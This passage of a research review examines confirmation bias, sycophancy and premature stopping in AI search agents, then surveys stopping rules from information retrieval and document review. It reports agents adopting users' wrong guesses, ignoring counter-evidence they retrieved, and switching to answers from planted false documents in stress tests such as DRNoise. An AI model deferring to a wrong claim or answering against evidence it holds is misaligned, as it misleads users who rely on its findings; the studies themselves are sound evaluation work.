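Accuracy did not clearly fall either. Qwen3.5's score dropped three points with the guess, but it had dropped four when its runs without a guess were repeated, and Nemotron's score rose. Presumably the guess mostly replaced other wrong answers or no answer. Confirmation-biased retrieval, by definition, requires a loss of accuracy, so this experiment gives no evidence of it.

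The agents also had more chances to recover than those in the fictional worlds. Qwen3.5 ran about 15 searches per question and Nemotron ran between eight and nine, with five results per search, and the questions contain many clues besides the name. A single leading query therefore has less effect. The models differ too, so the comparison with Luna and Sol can't show which of these factors caused the different results.

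In a smaller test, with 25 or 26 questions per agent, Pagadala and colleagues placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first results. If a wrong guess makes agents avoid counter-evidence, they should open such a page less often when given one. Nemotron opened one in 38% of runs without the guess and 46% with it, while Qwen3.5 did so in 40% without it and 36% with it. Both agents often left the page unopened, but the guess did not appear to be the reason, although the samples are too small to be sure.

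*(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) found the opposite pattern, with large changes in the retrieved evidence but broadly stable verdicts. In the fact-checking system it tested, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes an imaginary fact-check of a claim, which then serves as the search query. For each of 500 claims, the model was told to write one passage in support, one against and one balanced. Searches with the supporting and opposing passages shared only 42% of their combined results. The model also sometimes refused to write in support of claims it judged false, which tilts such a system toward refutation before any search begins.

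Earlier studies had reported that answers match the tone of the query, whether positive or negative. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) examined questions about baby care and pregnancy, and found no such pattern in AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results, once it controlled for the topic and type of question. People ask about dangers in negative words and about benefits in positive ones, so answers can match queries in tone without any bias, and simple comparisons of the two can mislead.

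### Does it matter who holds the hypothesis?

Luna and the other models could be failing because they treat the user's guess as evidence. Giving it a little weight is reasonable, because a user who names an author may know something. In Xiao and Yu's worlds, correct guesses raised accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points, and the gain was detectable in seven of nine models. Luna gained the most from a correct guess and lost the most from a wrong one. Based on those results, a user's guess would improve Luna's average accuracy if users guess right more than about 59% of the time, but that wouldn't help someone who uses an agent to find out whether they are wrong.

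Sycophancy would produce much the same results as trust, and one way to distinguish them is to change who makes the wrong guess. Pagadala and colleagues compared wrong guesses in the user's turn with wrong guesses in the assistant's earlier turn. Qwen3.5 adopted the user's guess in 20.0% of runs and the assistant's in 11.7%, while Nemotron adopted them in 20.7% and 17.7%. The wording also differed slightly between the two speakers, so these gaps may not reflect deference to the user. With identical wording, Qwen3.5 adopted the user's guess seven percentage points more often than the assistant's, and Nemotron seven points less often. The average difference was therefore zero, with an uncertainty of six points either way.

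Experiments without a search tool also suggest that much of the effect comes simply from the answer appearing in the prompt. *Not One Belief* (2026) separated the user's attitude, such as "I think you are wrong", from the answer the user states. For short factual questions, the stated answer accounted for almost all of the effect. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that models often shift toward a claim even when the prompt attributes it to someone other than the user. They also found that an intervention that reduced sycophancy made models worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources, which suggests that sycophancy and accepting corrections share a mechanism.

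The source of a claim still makes some difference. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 14 models on 42,000 questions and found all of them susceptible to users' opinions. Presenting the opinion as shared with the model ("we think") changed the answers most, and attributing it to another AI changed them least. None of these three studies shows how an agent's searches are affected.

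Pagadala and colleagues isolated the reading stage by removing the search tool and giving four open models the same passages with and without a wrong answer in the conversation, on 709 questions. When the passages contained the right answer and an earlier assistant turn flatly stated the wrong one, Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b stayed within about two points of their usual accuracy of above 90%. Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 57.2%. It fell to 40.3% when the user claimed to be certain and asked for confirmation. Since the passages were identical, the loss must come from how Nemotron used them. GLM-5 and MiniMax failed in a similar way after opening counter-evidence.

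The insistent user also lowered gpt-oss-120b's score by about 12.6 points, but for a different reason. The model declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user. The request for confirmation may have caused some of these non-answers, because a model that cannot confirm a claim may just reply that it can't.

The wrong answer had far more influence when the passages did not settle the question. Of the definite answers, 82% repeated the assistant's confident error when the passages were on topic but lacked the answer, 53% when they contained part of the evidence, and 9% when they contained all of it. A wrong hypothesis therefore seems to do the most harm when the search has not found evidence to correct it, so retrieval quality matters even for a model that reads fairly.

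An agent that searches for a user's own guess and returns three pages that support it can make the user more confident without good reason. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) works through a similar case, in which a user tells a chatbot about a hypothesis and the chatbot replies with an example picked as if the hypothesis were true. The user mistakes the example for independent evidence and grows more confident, even without any confirmation bias of their own.

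### Hypotheses the agents form themselves

Self-generated hypotheses had smaller and less consistent effects in Xiao and Yu's experiment. Across models, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 6.0 points to a gain of 9.5, and only GLM-5's gain was detectable. This is weak evidence that agents treat their own ideas fairly, because the people and books in these worlds are fictional, so a model has nothing to base a guess on and little reason to hold on to it.

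On real questions, agents do search from their own ideas. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traced the key information in each search query on BrowseComp-Plus to where it first appeared. In every model it examined, more than half of the queries took that information from the model's own reasoning instead of a retrieved document, and the share passed 60% later in the runs. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, that evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. Ning and colleagues found that later queries share many words with earlier results, which is compatible with queries starting from the model's own ideas because a query can borrow words from a page while testing the model's own guess.

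*SciExplore* (2026) also reports that agents guess an answer and then verify it, whereas human experts tend to narrow a search with filters and explicit names. Guessing and verifying is sensible when looking for a single person or place, for the reasons Klayman and Ha gave. It becomes a bias only if the agent treats a weak match as confirmation or ignores a mismatch. Jhaveri and colleagues could distinguish the sensible strategy from the bias in their number game because every test had a true answer, but this can't be done by counting where queries come from.

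*LiveBrowseComp* also removed from the collection every document that supported the right answer, then let the agents search the rest. Without a search tool, six models got at least one right answer in four attempts on an average of 26.1% of the questions. When they searched the depleted collection, they scored 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The paper interprets this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already believe.

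The result could be explained at least as well by agents being too easily swayed as by agents clinging to their first idea. Agents that clung to their first idea would have scored about the same as they did without searching, since their memory had not changed. Instead, the agents seem to have dropped right answers when the search did not support them, or followed the misleading documents still in the collection. This is a failure to weigh evidence properly, but not stubbornness. MiniMax was also one of the models that most often accepted a wrong name from the user in the fictional worlds, as an easily swayed model would.

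### First results and dead ends

The search itself can bias an agent toward an answer. In Xiao and Yu's experiment on the order of results, several models did worse when the misleading document came first, including Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, which had not been swayed by the user's wrong guess. Opus 5 adopted the wrong answer 26 percentage points more often with that order.

When the misleading document was the top result, Opus 5 opened a document supporting the right answer in 58 of 200 runs. It never adopted the wrong answer in those runs, but it did in 43% of the other 142, or 37% after an audit excluded some answers that only mentioned the wrong name. This fits an agent that reads the top result and stops. It doesn't prove that opening the other document would have prevented the wrong answers, because Opus 5 chose when to open it and may have done so in the easier cases.

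GPT-5.6 Sol opened a document supporting the right answer in 193 runs and still adopted the wrong answer in 69% of them. But in the experiment with the user's guess, Sol never adopted the wrong answer after opening counter-evidence. The same model can therefore fail at different points on different kinds of question, so testing an agent on one kind does little to predict how it will fail on another.

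The order experiment also gave agents little evidence for choosing between the names. An agent had three tool calls, and the first page held one document for each name. If it searched once and opened both, it had read two short documents that contradicted each other, with no obvious reason to trust either. The full collection favoured the right name by three documents to two, but an agent had to search further to find that out. Order hardly mattered when agents received all five documents at once. Declining to choose is a fair response to the three-call version, and GLM-5 did so in 89% of its runs, which helps explain why it had the smallest order effect. The models that chose a name were often breaking a tie in favour of the first document. This still matters because users may not realise that there was a tie.

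The order of search results can change an agent's later searches as well as its conclusion. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected a public deep-research agent to a fixed set of documents on contested claims. They ran each task twice, once with the supporting documents ranked first and once with the opposing documents first. Both runs in a pair began with the same query. By the fourth search, 63.9% of the pairs had different queries, and 75.0% had read a different sequence of documents. Some of this was bound to happen because the top documents were different by design, and a different query isn't necessarily a slanted one.

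Xiao and Yu's remaining experiment gave agents a history of failed work. In one question, the agent had to find which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The useful trail leads through a delegation from an observatory to the answer, Cobalt Laboratories, while a false trail leads through the organising committee to an unrelated company. Before the agent started, its record already contained up to ten fabricated searches along the false trail, consistent with what the search tool would have returned. The agent then had 12 calls of its own. It counted as having changed strategy if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the useful trail.

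A long history might make an agent less likely to change strategy whatever it contains, so some runs began with ten irrelevant searches of about the same length as the dead end. Qwen3-Next changed strategy in 100% of runs with no history, 87% with the irrelevant history and 23.5% with the dead end. Length therefore explains 13 points of the drop, and the dead end explains the other 63.5. The dead end had a much smaller effect on most of the other models. Seven of them changed strategy 3.6 to 17.4 points less often after the dead end than after the irrelevant history, and MiniMax M2.5 was unaffected. Fable 5 was not tested because its safety filter blocks fabricated tool records.

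It seems more likely that the agents persisted with a failing plan because they continued whatever line of search was in their record than because they had invested in the plan themselves, as people often do. Xiao and Yu described the same steps either as the agent's own or as notes from a previous assistant, and detected no difference in any model. If investment were the reason, agents should have found it easier to abandon someone else's work.

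In another version nothing was fabricated, but the search tool steered the agent's first five searches toward the dead end. Qwen3-Next reached the sixth search, the first normal one, in only 25 of 200 runs, and changed strategy in 24 of those. Opus 5 reached the sixth search in 199 runs and changed strategy in 85% of them. The runs that reached a sixth search are not a random sample, but Qwen3-Next's main obstacle in this version was that its runs usually ended before it had a real chance to change direction.

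The newest models Xiao and Yu tested are Opus 5, Fable 5 and the two versions of GPT-5.6. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, but neither Xiao and Yu nor Pagadala and colleagues tested those or any of Google's Gemini models. The small Haiku 4.5 was the only Anthropic model that lost accuracy because of a wrong guess. But the GPT-5.6 models lost more accuracy than any others, including the older open models, so a newer or more capable model is not necessarily less affected by a wrong guess.

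## Which rules for ending a search has information retrieval worked out?

Xiao and Yu told their agents to answer "when you are confident" and capped their tool calls, but gave them no other rule for ending a search. People rarely have a clearer rule. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, have described the rules of thumb that people seem to follow and designed statistical rules that limit the risk of stopping too early.

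### When people feel they have enough

In interviews, people often say they stopped searching because what they had found felt good enough. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" for accepting the first option that meets some standard rather than looking for the best one. This is often sensible, because searching takes time. But *Searching and Stopping* (Maxwell, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which senior arts administrators often stopped because they were satisfied, even though they believed more information was available.

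In 1995 the decision researcher Nickles proposed four rules that people might use to judge what is "good enough". Browne, Pitts and Wetherbe later added a fifth, the single criterion rule. The table applies all five to the question of whether magnesium improves sleep.

| Rule | The searcher stops when | Example | Can one supporting page be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental list | Every item on a list made beforehand is covered | The list is dose, side effects and trial results | Yes, if the page covers the whole list |
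| Single criterion | There is enough information on the one thing that matters most | The searcher only wants to know whether people fell asleep faster | Yes |
| Magnitude threshold | The total amount of information seems sufficient | "I've read enough about magnesium" | Yes, if the threshold is low |
| Difference threshold | A new page adds nothing new | The third article repeats the first two | No, it takes a second page to compare |
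| Representational stability | The searcher's overall picture stops changing | Several more pages leave the picture as it was | No, it takes further pages to see this |

The difference threshold and representational stability require the searcher to read further pages, but they don't require any of those pages to disagree with the earlier ones. An agent that keeps searching for "magnesium sleep benefits" will soon find articles that repeat what it has read. Its picture stops changing because its queries never reach the large trial. Nickles's closely related rule, under which the searcher stops once their tentative conclusions no longer change, has the same problem. Balog and Zhai (2024) call this rule propositional stability in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*. A mental list offers some protection if it includes the best evidence against the current answer.

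Browne, Pitts and Wetherbe tested the five rules in 2007. They asked 115 students to find a television on a shop's website, a job at Amazon, and a map of the Battle of Fallen Timbers, which they then had to draw from memory. After each task, the students explained why they stopped, and coders matched the explanations to the rules. The researchers expected students to use a mental list or a single criterion when they knew in advance what they needed. For an unfamiliar task with no obvious checklist, such as the map, the researchers expected them to use a magnitude threshold or representational stability.

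The results mostly fitted. In *Cognitive Stopping Rules in a New Online Reality*, Gerhart and Windsor (2017) repeated the experiment with 124 students and found much the same pattern.

| Task | Most common rule | Share of students, 2007 | Share of students, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | Mental list | 54.8% | 54.0% |
| Job | Mental list | 54.8% | 50.0% |
| Map | Magnitude threshold | 48.7% | 57.3% |

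People's explanations may not match what made them stop, and they are hard to classify. Gerhart and Windsor's three coders initially agreed only modestly, scoring 0.396 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The share of students who used a single criterion for the television rose from 15.7% in 2007 to 24.2%, which Gerhart and Windsor attribute to greater experience with online shopping. But some of the rise may come from the coding, because the coders labelled 12 of 372 answers "other", compared with 46 of 345 in 2007.

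Many of the questions used to test research agents supply a list of clues that the right answer must fit. The list only helps if the agent honestly checks its answer against it, which Liu and Zhu's agent did not do when it answered with the Himalayan monal.

### Leaving a page, a query or the whole search

Balog and Zhai distinguish three decisions to stop. A person can leave a results page without opening anything, stop reading down the results of one query, or end the whole search session. Leaving without opening anything isn't necessarily a failure, because a snippet may already contain the answer. People may end a session simply because they can't think of another query.

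Agents rarely have to decide how far to read down a list, because the harness often returns only a few results per query. The decisions that matter most are whether to open any of those results and whether to search again. Premature stopping means ending the session too early, but leaving a single query early does little harm if the next query is better.

The best-known theory of when to leave a query comes from biology. In 1976 Eric Charnov worked out when an animal feeding on a patch of berries should move to another, given that the berries get harder to find and travelling takes time. According to his marginal value theorem, the animal should leave when the patch yields food more slowly than the animal's average rate over the whole trip, including travel. Pirolli and Card applied this to people looking for information. In their information foraging theory, the results of a query correspond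 to the patch, and writing a new query corresponds to travelling.

Let $t_q$ be the time it takes to write a query, $t_d$ the time to read a document, and $g_i$ the number of useful facts in the $i$th document on the list. If all queries return similar lists, with the most useful documents first, a searcher who has read $n$ documents should move on when

$$\frac{g_{n+1}}{t_d} < \frac{g_1 + \dots + g_n}{t_q + n\,t_d}$$

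Suppose a query takes 15 seconds, reading a document takes 20, and the first three documents contain four, two and one useful facts. After one document, the searcher has found four facts in 35 seconds, or 6.9 per minute. The second document would yield only 6 per minute, so it's better to write a new query. If a query took 60 seconds, the average after one document would be 3 per minute, and the searcher should read the second document too but stop before the third.

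An agent can write a query in a few words, while opening a document may add thousands of words to its context. The theorem therefore implies that an agent should try many queries and open few documents. The agents in Liu and Zhu's tests searched far more often than they opened anything, though there is no evidence that they were weighing how many words each action would add.

The theorem covers how to find facts quickly but not whether those facts settle the question. It also depends on what the searcher counts as useful, so an agent that counts only supporting pages will leave a query as soon as the results begin to contradict its answer.

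### Testing the rules on simulated searchers

Maxwell and colleagues tested several rules for leaving a query with a program that imitates a person searching. The program sends a query, reads the snippets from the top, opens some of the documents, and marks the ones that seem relevant. It continues down the list until a stopping rule triggers the next query. Its timings came from an earlier study of 48 people, who took an average of 15.1 seconds to write a query, 1.3 seconds to read a snippet and 21.45 seconds to read a document. The program also made mistakes at the same rate as those people, who clicked on 36% of relevant snippets and 21% of irrelevant ones.

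Each simulated searcher had 20 minutes to find as many relevant documents as possible. The searcher alternated between bad single-word queries and better three-word ones, so a good rule had to make it abandon the bad ones quickly. Maxwell and colleagues tested each rule at a range of settings on 50 topics in each of two collections, one of news articles and one of web pages. Searchers earned one point for a somewhat relevant document and two for a very relevant one.

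| The searcher leaves a query after | Best average score, news | Best average score, web |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of snippets | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| A total number of irrelevant snippets | 8.3 | 5.6 |
| A number of irrelevant snippets in a row | 8.6 | 5.5 |
| The rate of gain falls below a set level | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| A snippet shares too many words with earlier ones | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| A snippet's word frequencies are too close to those of earlier ones | 6.3 | 3.9 |

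Counting irrelevant snippets is called the frustration rule. Neither version did detectably better or worse than stopping at a well-chosen fixed depth, and the other three rules did significantly worse. The rule based on foraging theory may have done poorly because it used the same rate for every topic, even though some topics have many more relevant documents than others.

Maxwell and colleagues then applied the rules to the 48 people's queries. Leaving after nine irrelevant snippets in total was the best predictor of where people stopped clicking, but leaving after 13 snippets of any kind was almost as good. The people scored 12.6 on average. They would have scored 19.6 if they had left each query after five irrelevant snippets in a row, although scores varied widely.

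Reading further down a list is not a sign of a better search. *Searching, Stopping and User Modelling* (Maxwell, 2020) used later simulations to model how well people judge whether a results page is worth reading. Searchers modelled on the 15 best judges read to an average depth of 4.55 results per query and scored 2.45. Those modelled on the 15 worst read to a depth of 12.11 and scored 1.19.

None of these simulations shows when to end a whole search, because a time limit ended each one. Maxwell and colleagues also left out the mental list and the satisfaction rule, under which a searcher stops after finding a set number of relevant documents. Neither suits a task where the goal is to find as many as possible. But with the number set to one, the satisfaction rule would have an agent answer after its first supporting source.

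### When one document is enough

For some questions, stopping at the first good source is right. Piwowarski, Dupret and Lalmas (2012), in *Beyond Cumulated Gain and Average Precision*, give the example of a navigational query, in which a person wants to reach a particular page and needs only one relevant result. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, contrast two tasks. A patent examiner who finds one earlier document describing the same invention can reject the application at once. A reviewer who wants to know whether a medical test is accurate enough to adopt has to combine many studies, because no single study is enough to decide.

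The agent's question about magnesium is of the second kind if the user asks whether it improves sleep. If the user only asks whether anyone has tested it against a placebo, the question is of the first kind, and one trial is enough for a "yes". A "no" takes much more searching. Suppose the examiner thinks there is a 50% chance that earlier art exists, and an 80% chance that the documents read so far would have included it if it did. Finding nothing still leaves a 17% chance that it exists.

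Fletcher and Stevenson's rule weighs the value of reading another document against its cost. Let $V$ be the average improvement in the decision if the examiner could learn the truth for free, $\rho$ the probability that the next document is decisive, and $c$ the cost of reading it. The examiner continues as long as

$$\rho V > c$$

$V$ shrinks as the decision becomes clearer, and $\rho$ shrinks as the ranking gets worse. In the patent case, however, the formula undervalues the next document. When the examiner is leaning towards granting the patent, a decisive document is worth $\rho V / b$ on average, where $b$ is the current probability that earlier art exists. If $b$ is 10%, the formula gives the document a tenth of its true value, and the examiner stops sooner than is optimal under the theory.

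In one of Fletcher and Stevenson's patent experiments, this rule led to the right decision 89.1% of the time after an average of 3.4 documents. Reading a fixed 100 documents raised this to 95.8%, and a method designed to find a set share of all relevant documents reached 100% but required reading 2,148. After subtracting a penalty for reading, the new rule scored highest, at 0.225, against 0.142 for the fixed 100 documents and −1.898 for the third method. This ranking depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty should be much smaller for an agent than for a patent examiner, the same reasoning would have the agent read further.

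### Wald's test

Questions that no single document can settle need a rule for adding up evidence. The statistician Abraham Wald developed one in the 1940s, mainly for factories that had to accept or reject batches of goods. Under his method, described in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945), an inspector examines one item after another until the total evidence is strong enough to decide. A magnitude threshold is an informal version of the same idea.

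For a claim such as "magnesium improves sleep", the test multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the pages seen so far:

$$\Lambda_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(D_i \mid \text{true})}{P(D_i \mid \text{false})}$$

Let $\alpha$ be the acceptable risk of accepting a false claim and $\beta$ the acceptable risk of rejecting a true one. The searcher then

- accepts the claim if $\Lambda_n \ge (1-\beta)/\alpha$,
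- rejects it if $\Lambda_n \le \beta/(1-\alpha)$, and
- reads another page otherwise.

If both risks are 5%, the upper limit is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 and the lower limit is 1/19. The actual error rates come close to the chosen ones, even though the searcher checks the total after every page. In 1948 Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average.

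In the earlier example, a supporting page had a likelihood ratio of 4.5 after the neutral query and 1.1875 after the leading one. Two supporting pages from neutral queries give 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25, which passes the stopping threshold of 19. With leading queries, passing it takes eighteen supporting pages.

| | Neutral queries | Leading queries |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting pages needed if every page supports the claim | 2 | 18 |
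| Average number of searches needed if the claim is true | about 3 | about 30 |
| Chance that the first two pages both support the claim if it is false | 4% | 64% |

Stopping after two supporting pages is a reasonable rule if an agent's queries are neutral, but it is dangerous if they are leading, because the agent can find support for a false claim and stop too early. To correct for this, the agent would have to know that its queries were leading and estimate how often such queries find support for false claims.

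The calculation also assumes that the pages are independent. As stated in TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*, the test requires independent observations that follow the same distribution. If the second page copies the first, its likelihood ratio is 1, and an agent that uses 4.5 instead will stop with much less evidence than it has counted.

### Stopping in document review

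Lawyers and medical researchers often have to find nearly all the relevant documents in a large collection. One side in a lawsuit may have to hand over every relevant document it holds, and a systematic review could reach a biased conclusion if it misses some studies. Software can rank the documents by how relevant they seem, and update the ranking as reviewers make decisions, so that most of the relevant ones come early. But the reviewers don't know how many relevant documents remain, so they can't calculate their recall, which is the share of all relevant documents they have found.

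Under the knee method, reviewers look for a bend in the curve that plots relevant documents found against documents read. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes the method as approximating the curve with two straight lines and comparing their slopes. As a simplified example, suppose reviewers find 90 relevant documents among the first 500 and six among the next 500. The slope has fallen by a factor of 15. The method's inventors, Cormack and Grossman, suggested stopping at a factor of 6 if the goal is 70% recall, so these reviewers would stop. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (2023) points out that reviewers can't tell from the bend what recall they have reached or how confident they can be in it.

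The target method, also by Cormack and Grossman, does provide a guarantee. Reviewers first draw documents at random until they have found ten relevant ones. They then start a normal review and stop when it has found all ten of those documents. If the review had found less than 70% of the relevant documents, the chance that it had found all ten would be below $0.7^{10}$, or about 3%. The drawback is the extra reading. If 1% of the collection is relevant, reviewers have to read about 1,000 random documents to find the ten.

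Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, do the random sampling at the end instead. Suppose reviewers have found 95 relevant documents, have 1,000 left to read, and want to show that their recall is at least 95%.

1. If recall is below 95%, the collection must hold more than 100 relevant documents, so at least six of the 1,000 unread ones are relevant.
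2. The reviewers draw $n$ unread documents at random and find nothing relevant. If six relevant documents remain, the probability of this is

$$P = \binom{994}{n} \Big/ \binom{1000}{n}$$

3. This falls below 5% when $n$ reaches 393. The reviewers can then reject the hypothesis that recall is below 95%, and stop.

If the sample contains one relevant document, reviewers need to read more than 500. The test also requires more reading when relevant documents are rare. Reviewers who had found only 19 would have to rule out as few as two missing documents, which would mean reading 777 of the 1,000 documents. To be 95% sure of finding a single missing document, they would have to read 950.

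Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tried their method on 21 sets of documents from past reviews, with 100 runs on each. It missed the 95% target in 3.29% of runs and saved 15% of the reading on average. A variant that treats the most recently read documents as if they were a random sample missed the target in 0.95% of runs and saved 17%. Stopping after 50 irrelevant documents in a row saved 41%, but missed the target 39% of the time. This is the same kind of frustration rule that did well for Maxwell's simulated searchers, but those searchers went on to another query, so they missed a few documents if they stopped too early, whereas reviewers who do so never find the rest. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen did not formally correct their method for repeated testing as the reading goes on, although errors stayed below 5% in their experiments.

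Reviewers still have no agreed rule for when to stop. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteris*, note that the handbook of Cochrane, the main organisation for medical reviews, does not recommend stopping before reading everything. They argue that users should be able to set the recall they want and know how confident they can be of reaching it. Bin-Hezam (2025), in *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method*, trained a single model that users can set to different recall targets, but it offers no statistical guarantee of reaching them.

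A search doesn't always need high recall to reach the right answer. In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026), Fletcher and Stevenson tested a rule that ends the search once the 95% confidence interval for a medical test's accuracy lies entirely above or below the level that matters. They applied it to 135 questions from past reviews, once for each of two accuracy measures.

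| | Decision matches that from all the evidence | Documents left unread | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence rule, false positives | 97.0% | 85.3% | 30.9% |
| Confidence rule, sensitivity | 92.6% | 74.1% | 41.5% |
| Knee method, false positives | 99.3% | 74.7% | 90.9% |
| Knee method, sensitivity | 98.1% | 74.7% | 90.9% |

The confidence rule usually reached the same decision as a full review with under half the relevant studies. It did not clearly beat the knee method, which left as many documents unread for sensitivity and made fewer wrong decisions. The confidence rule was better at detecting when the evidence could not settle the question. It stopped when there was enough evidence and kept going when there wasn't in 80–82% of cases, against 59–73% for this version of the knee method. However, it checks an ordinary confidence interval after every study, which raises the risk of stopping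 too early by chance, whereas Wald's limits allow for repeated checks.

### What fails on the open web

The guarantees in document review depend on a fixed collection, which a research agent on the web doesn't have. The agent can't count the unread pages, and the pages it can reach depend on the search engine. The hypergeometric test requires the number of unread documents, so the agent can't run it.

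An agent also can't draw unread pages at random, because a search engine returns the pages that best match the agent's query. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's variant avoids random sampling, but it assumes that relevant documents are at least as common among those already read as among the rest. That is plausible when the software ranks documents by relevance to the question. But if a leading query causes them to be ranked by how well they match one answer, the counter-evidence ends up among the unread pages, and a long run of pages without any is weak evidence that none remains.

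An agent's search results are not independent, because web pages copy one another and the agent's later queries depend on what it has already read. An early page that mentions a wrong answer can shape the next three queries, whose results then look like three separate confirmations. The agent also judges relevance itself, whereas human reviewers do this in document review, and it may dismiss a page that contradicts its view.

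An agent could draw a random sample from a closed test collection, but it would have to read nearly all of the documents to reliably find a single one that contradicts its answer. In BrowseComp-Plus, which holds about 100,000 documents, it would have to read about 95,000 at random to have a 95% chance of finding that one. A search for "magnesium sleep placebo" might find the large trial at once, but no formula gives the chance that such a query will miss. Developers who want agents to stop at the right time have therefore mostly turned to training and to checks built into the harness.

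## Do agents stop once they find a source that states an answer?

Many agents do, even when the source is wrong and the same collection contains records that contradict it. *DRNoise* (Nie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 research tasks, each in two versions, the second of which adds an ordinary-looking document that states a wrong answer. GPT-5.4 got 81.7% of the tasks right without that document and 15.7% with it.

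An agent that accepts the false document follows the satisfaction rule with the number of sources set to one. The experiment tests premature stopping rather than confirmation-biased retrieval, because the agent has no favoured answer when the search begins. However, the document may give it one partway through.

### The supplier that delivered on time

In one task, the agent has to find the supplier whose safety certificate was still valid at the end of March 2024 and whose three shipments that month all arrived on time. No document states the right answer, Brindle Components, so the agent has to work it out from business records. A vendor directory gives each supplier a code: V-73 for Brindle Components, V-18 for Orison Fabrication and V-44 for Tern Alloy. Other records show when certifications expire, which supplier each shipment belongs to, and when each shipment was due and arrived.

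A separate chain of records leads to the same answer through payment codes and a log of arrivals at the gate. Every task has two such chains. Nie and colleagues wrote 1,650 of these records and mixed them into the BrowseComp-Plus collection.

The false document in this task is a short review from a fictional trade publication, ProcurementPulse. It names Orison Fabrication as the supplier that met both conditions but offers no evidence. All the true records are still in the collection, and they show the review is wrong. Rejecting Orison takes less work than finding the right supplier, Brindle, because a single late shipment or lapsed certificate is enough to rule Orison out. To settle on Brindle, the agent also has to check the other suppliers and know that it has seen every March shipment.

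The harness has one search tool, which returns five documents per query with snippets of up to 512 tokens (a few hundred words), and a run can last up to 100 rounds. The agent cannot open documents, but the snippets are long enough to contain all or most of a typical record, so an agent whose search returns a record has usually had the chance to read it.

| Model | Right without the false document | Right with it | Drop (points) | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
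|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 70.3 | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 87.7 | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 81.0 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 66.0 | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 7.3 | 61.3% |

These figures are averages of three runs. The last column leaves out tasks that the model failed even without the false document. Qwen3-32B had few right answers to lose, so its small drop doesn't show that it resisted the false document. MiMo and GPT-5.4 did equally well without the false document, but GPT-5.4 kept far more of its right answers when the document was present.

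Nearly all the new errors matched the planted answer. In the GPT-5.4 run that Nie and colleagues examined most closely, the model solved 81 tasks without the false document. With the document, it gave the planted answer on 68 of those tasks, stayed correct on 12 and gave a different wrong answer on one. Ten of the tasks have yes-or-no answers, so any wrong answer matches the planted one. The result is slightly stronger without those ten, as the model switched to the planted answer on at least 87% of the remaining tasks it had solved.

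The experiment shows what happens when a page that states an answer is wrong and the agent could have found out. These drops don't show how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because in every task the only document that states an answer outright is false. On the web, a trade review that names a supplier is often right, and trusting it saves time.

### Shorter searches, and true records in every run

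GPT-5.4 searched less when the false document was present, averaging 4.5 searches per task instead of 7.1. It retrieved a complete chain of records in 16 of the 100 runs, compared with 45 without the document. But all 100 runs with the false document retrieved at least one true record, so the agent always had a lead it could follow.

GPT-5.4 did not always need a complete chain to answer correctly. Without the false document, it solved 81 tasks but had only 45 complete chains, so it solved at least 36 from incomplete ones, perhaps by combining pieces of both chains or guessing among a few candidates. It also sometimes gave the false answer despite having a complete chain. With the false document, this happened in at least 10 of the 16 runs that had a complete chain, and those 10 were among the 68 tasks that switched to the false answer.

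Nie and colleagues picked out three trajectories that went wrong in different ways. The agent had solved all three tasks without the false document.

- In a task about a code name, the agent searched twice and got the same five documents both times. Nothing in them linked the experiment to a name, so both Blue Heron, the right answer, and Silver Larch, the planted one, were still possible. The agent answered Silver Larch.
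- Another task asked for a branch office whose battery storage was online in June. The agent retrieved a record that listed the battery at the Brookmere branch as under maintenance, and answered Brookmere anyway.
- A task like the one above asked which supplier had been on time throughout April. By the seventh search, the agent had records showing that Palisade Coatings qualified and that Rook Machining had delivered a shipment at 12:06 that was due at 11:30. The ninth search returned the late delivery again, but the agent still answered Rook Machining.

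Only the code-name case is clearly premature stopping. In the April case, the agent searched more with the false document than without it (nine searches versus five) and did worse. Three hand-picked cases can't show how common each kind of failure is.

### What changes the result

In further tests, all with GPT-5.4, Nie and colleagues found the same effect in another harness and with keyword search instead of search by meaning. MiroFlow, a research agent that divides the work between a main agent and a sub-agent, fell from 70% to 22% in a single run. With a keyword search engine, GPT-5.4 solved only 23 tasks without the false document, and it gave the planted answer to all 23 when the document was present.

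The table shows what happened when they changed the evidence or the instructions. The false document is present in every row.

| Change | Tasks right | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|
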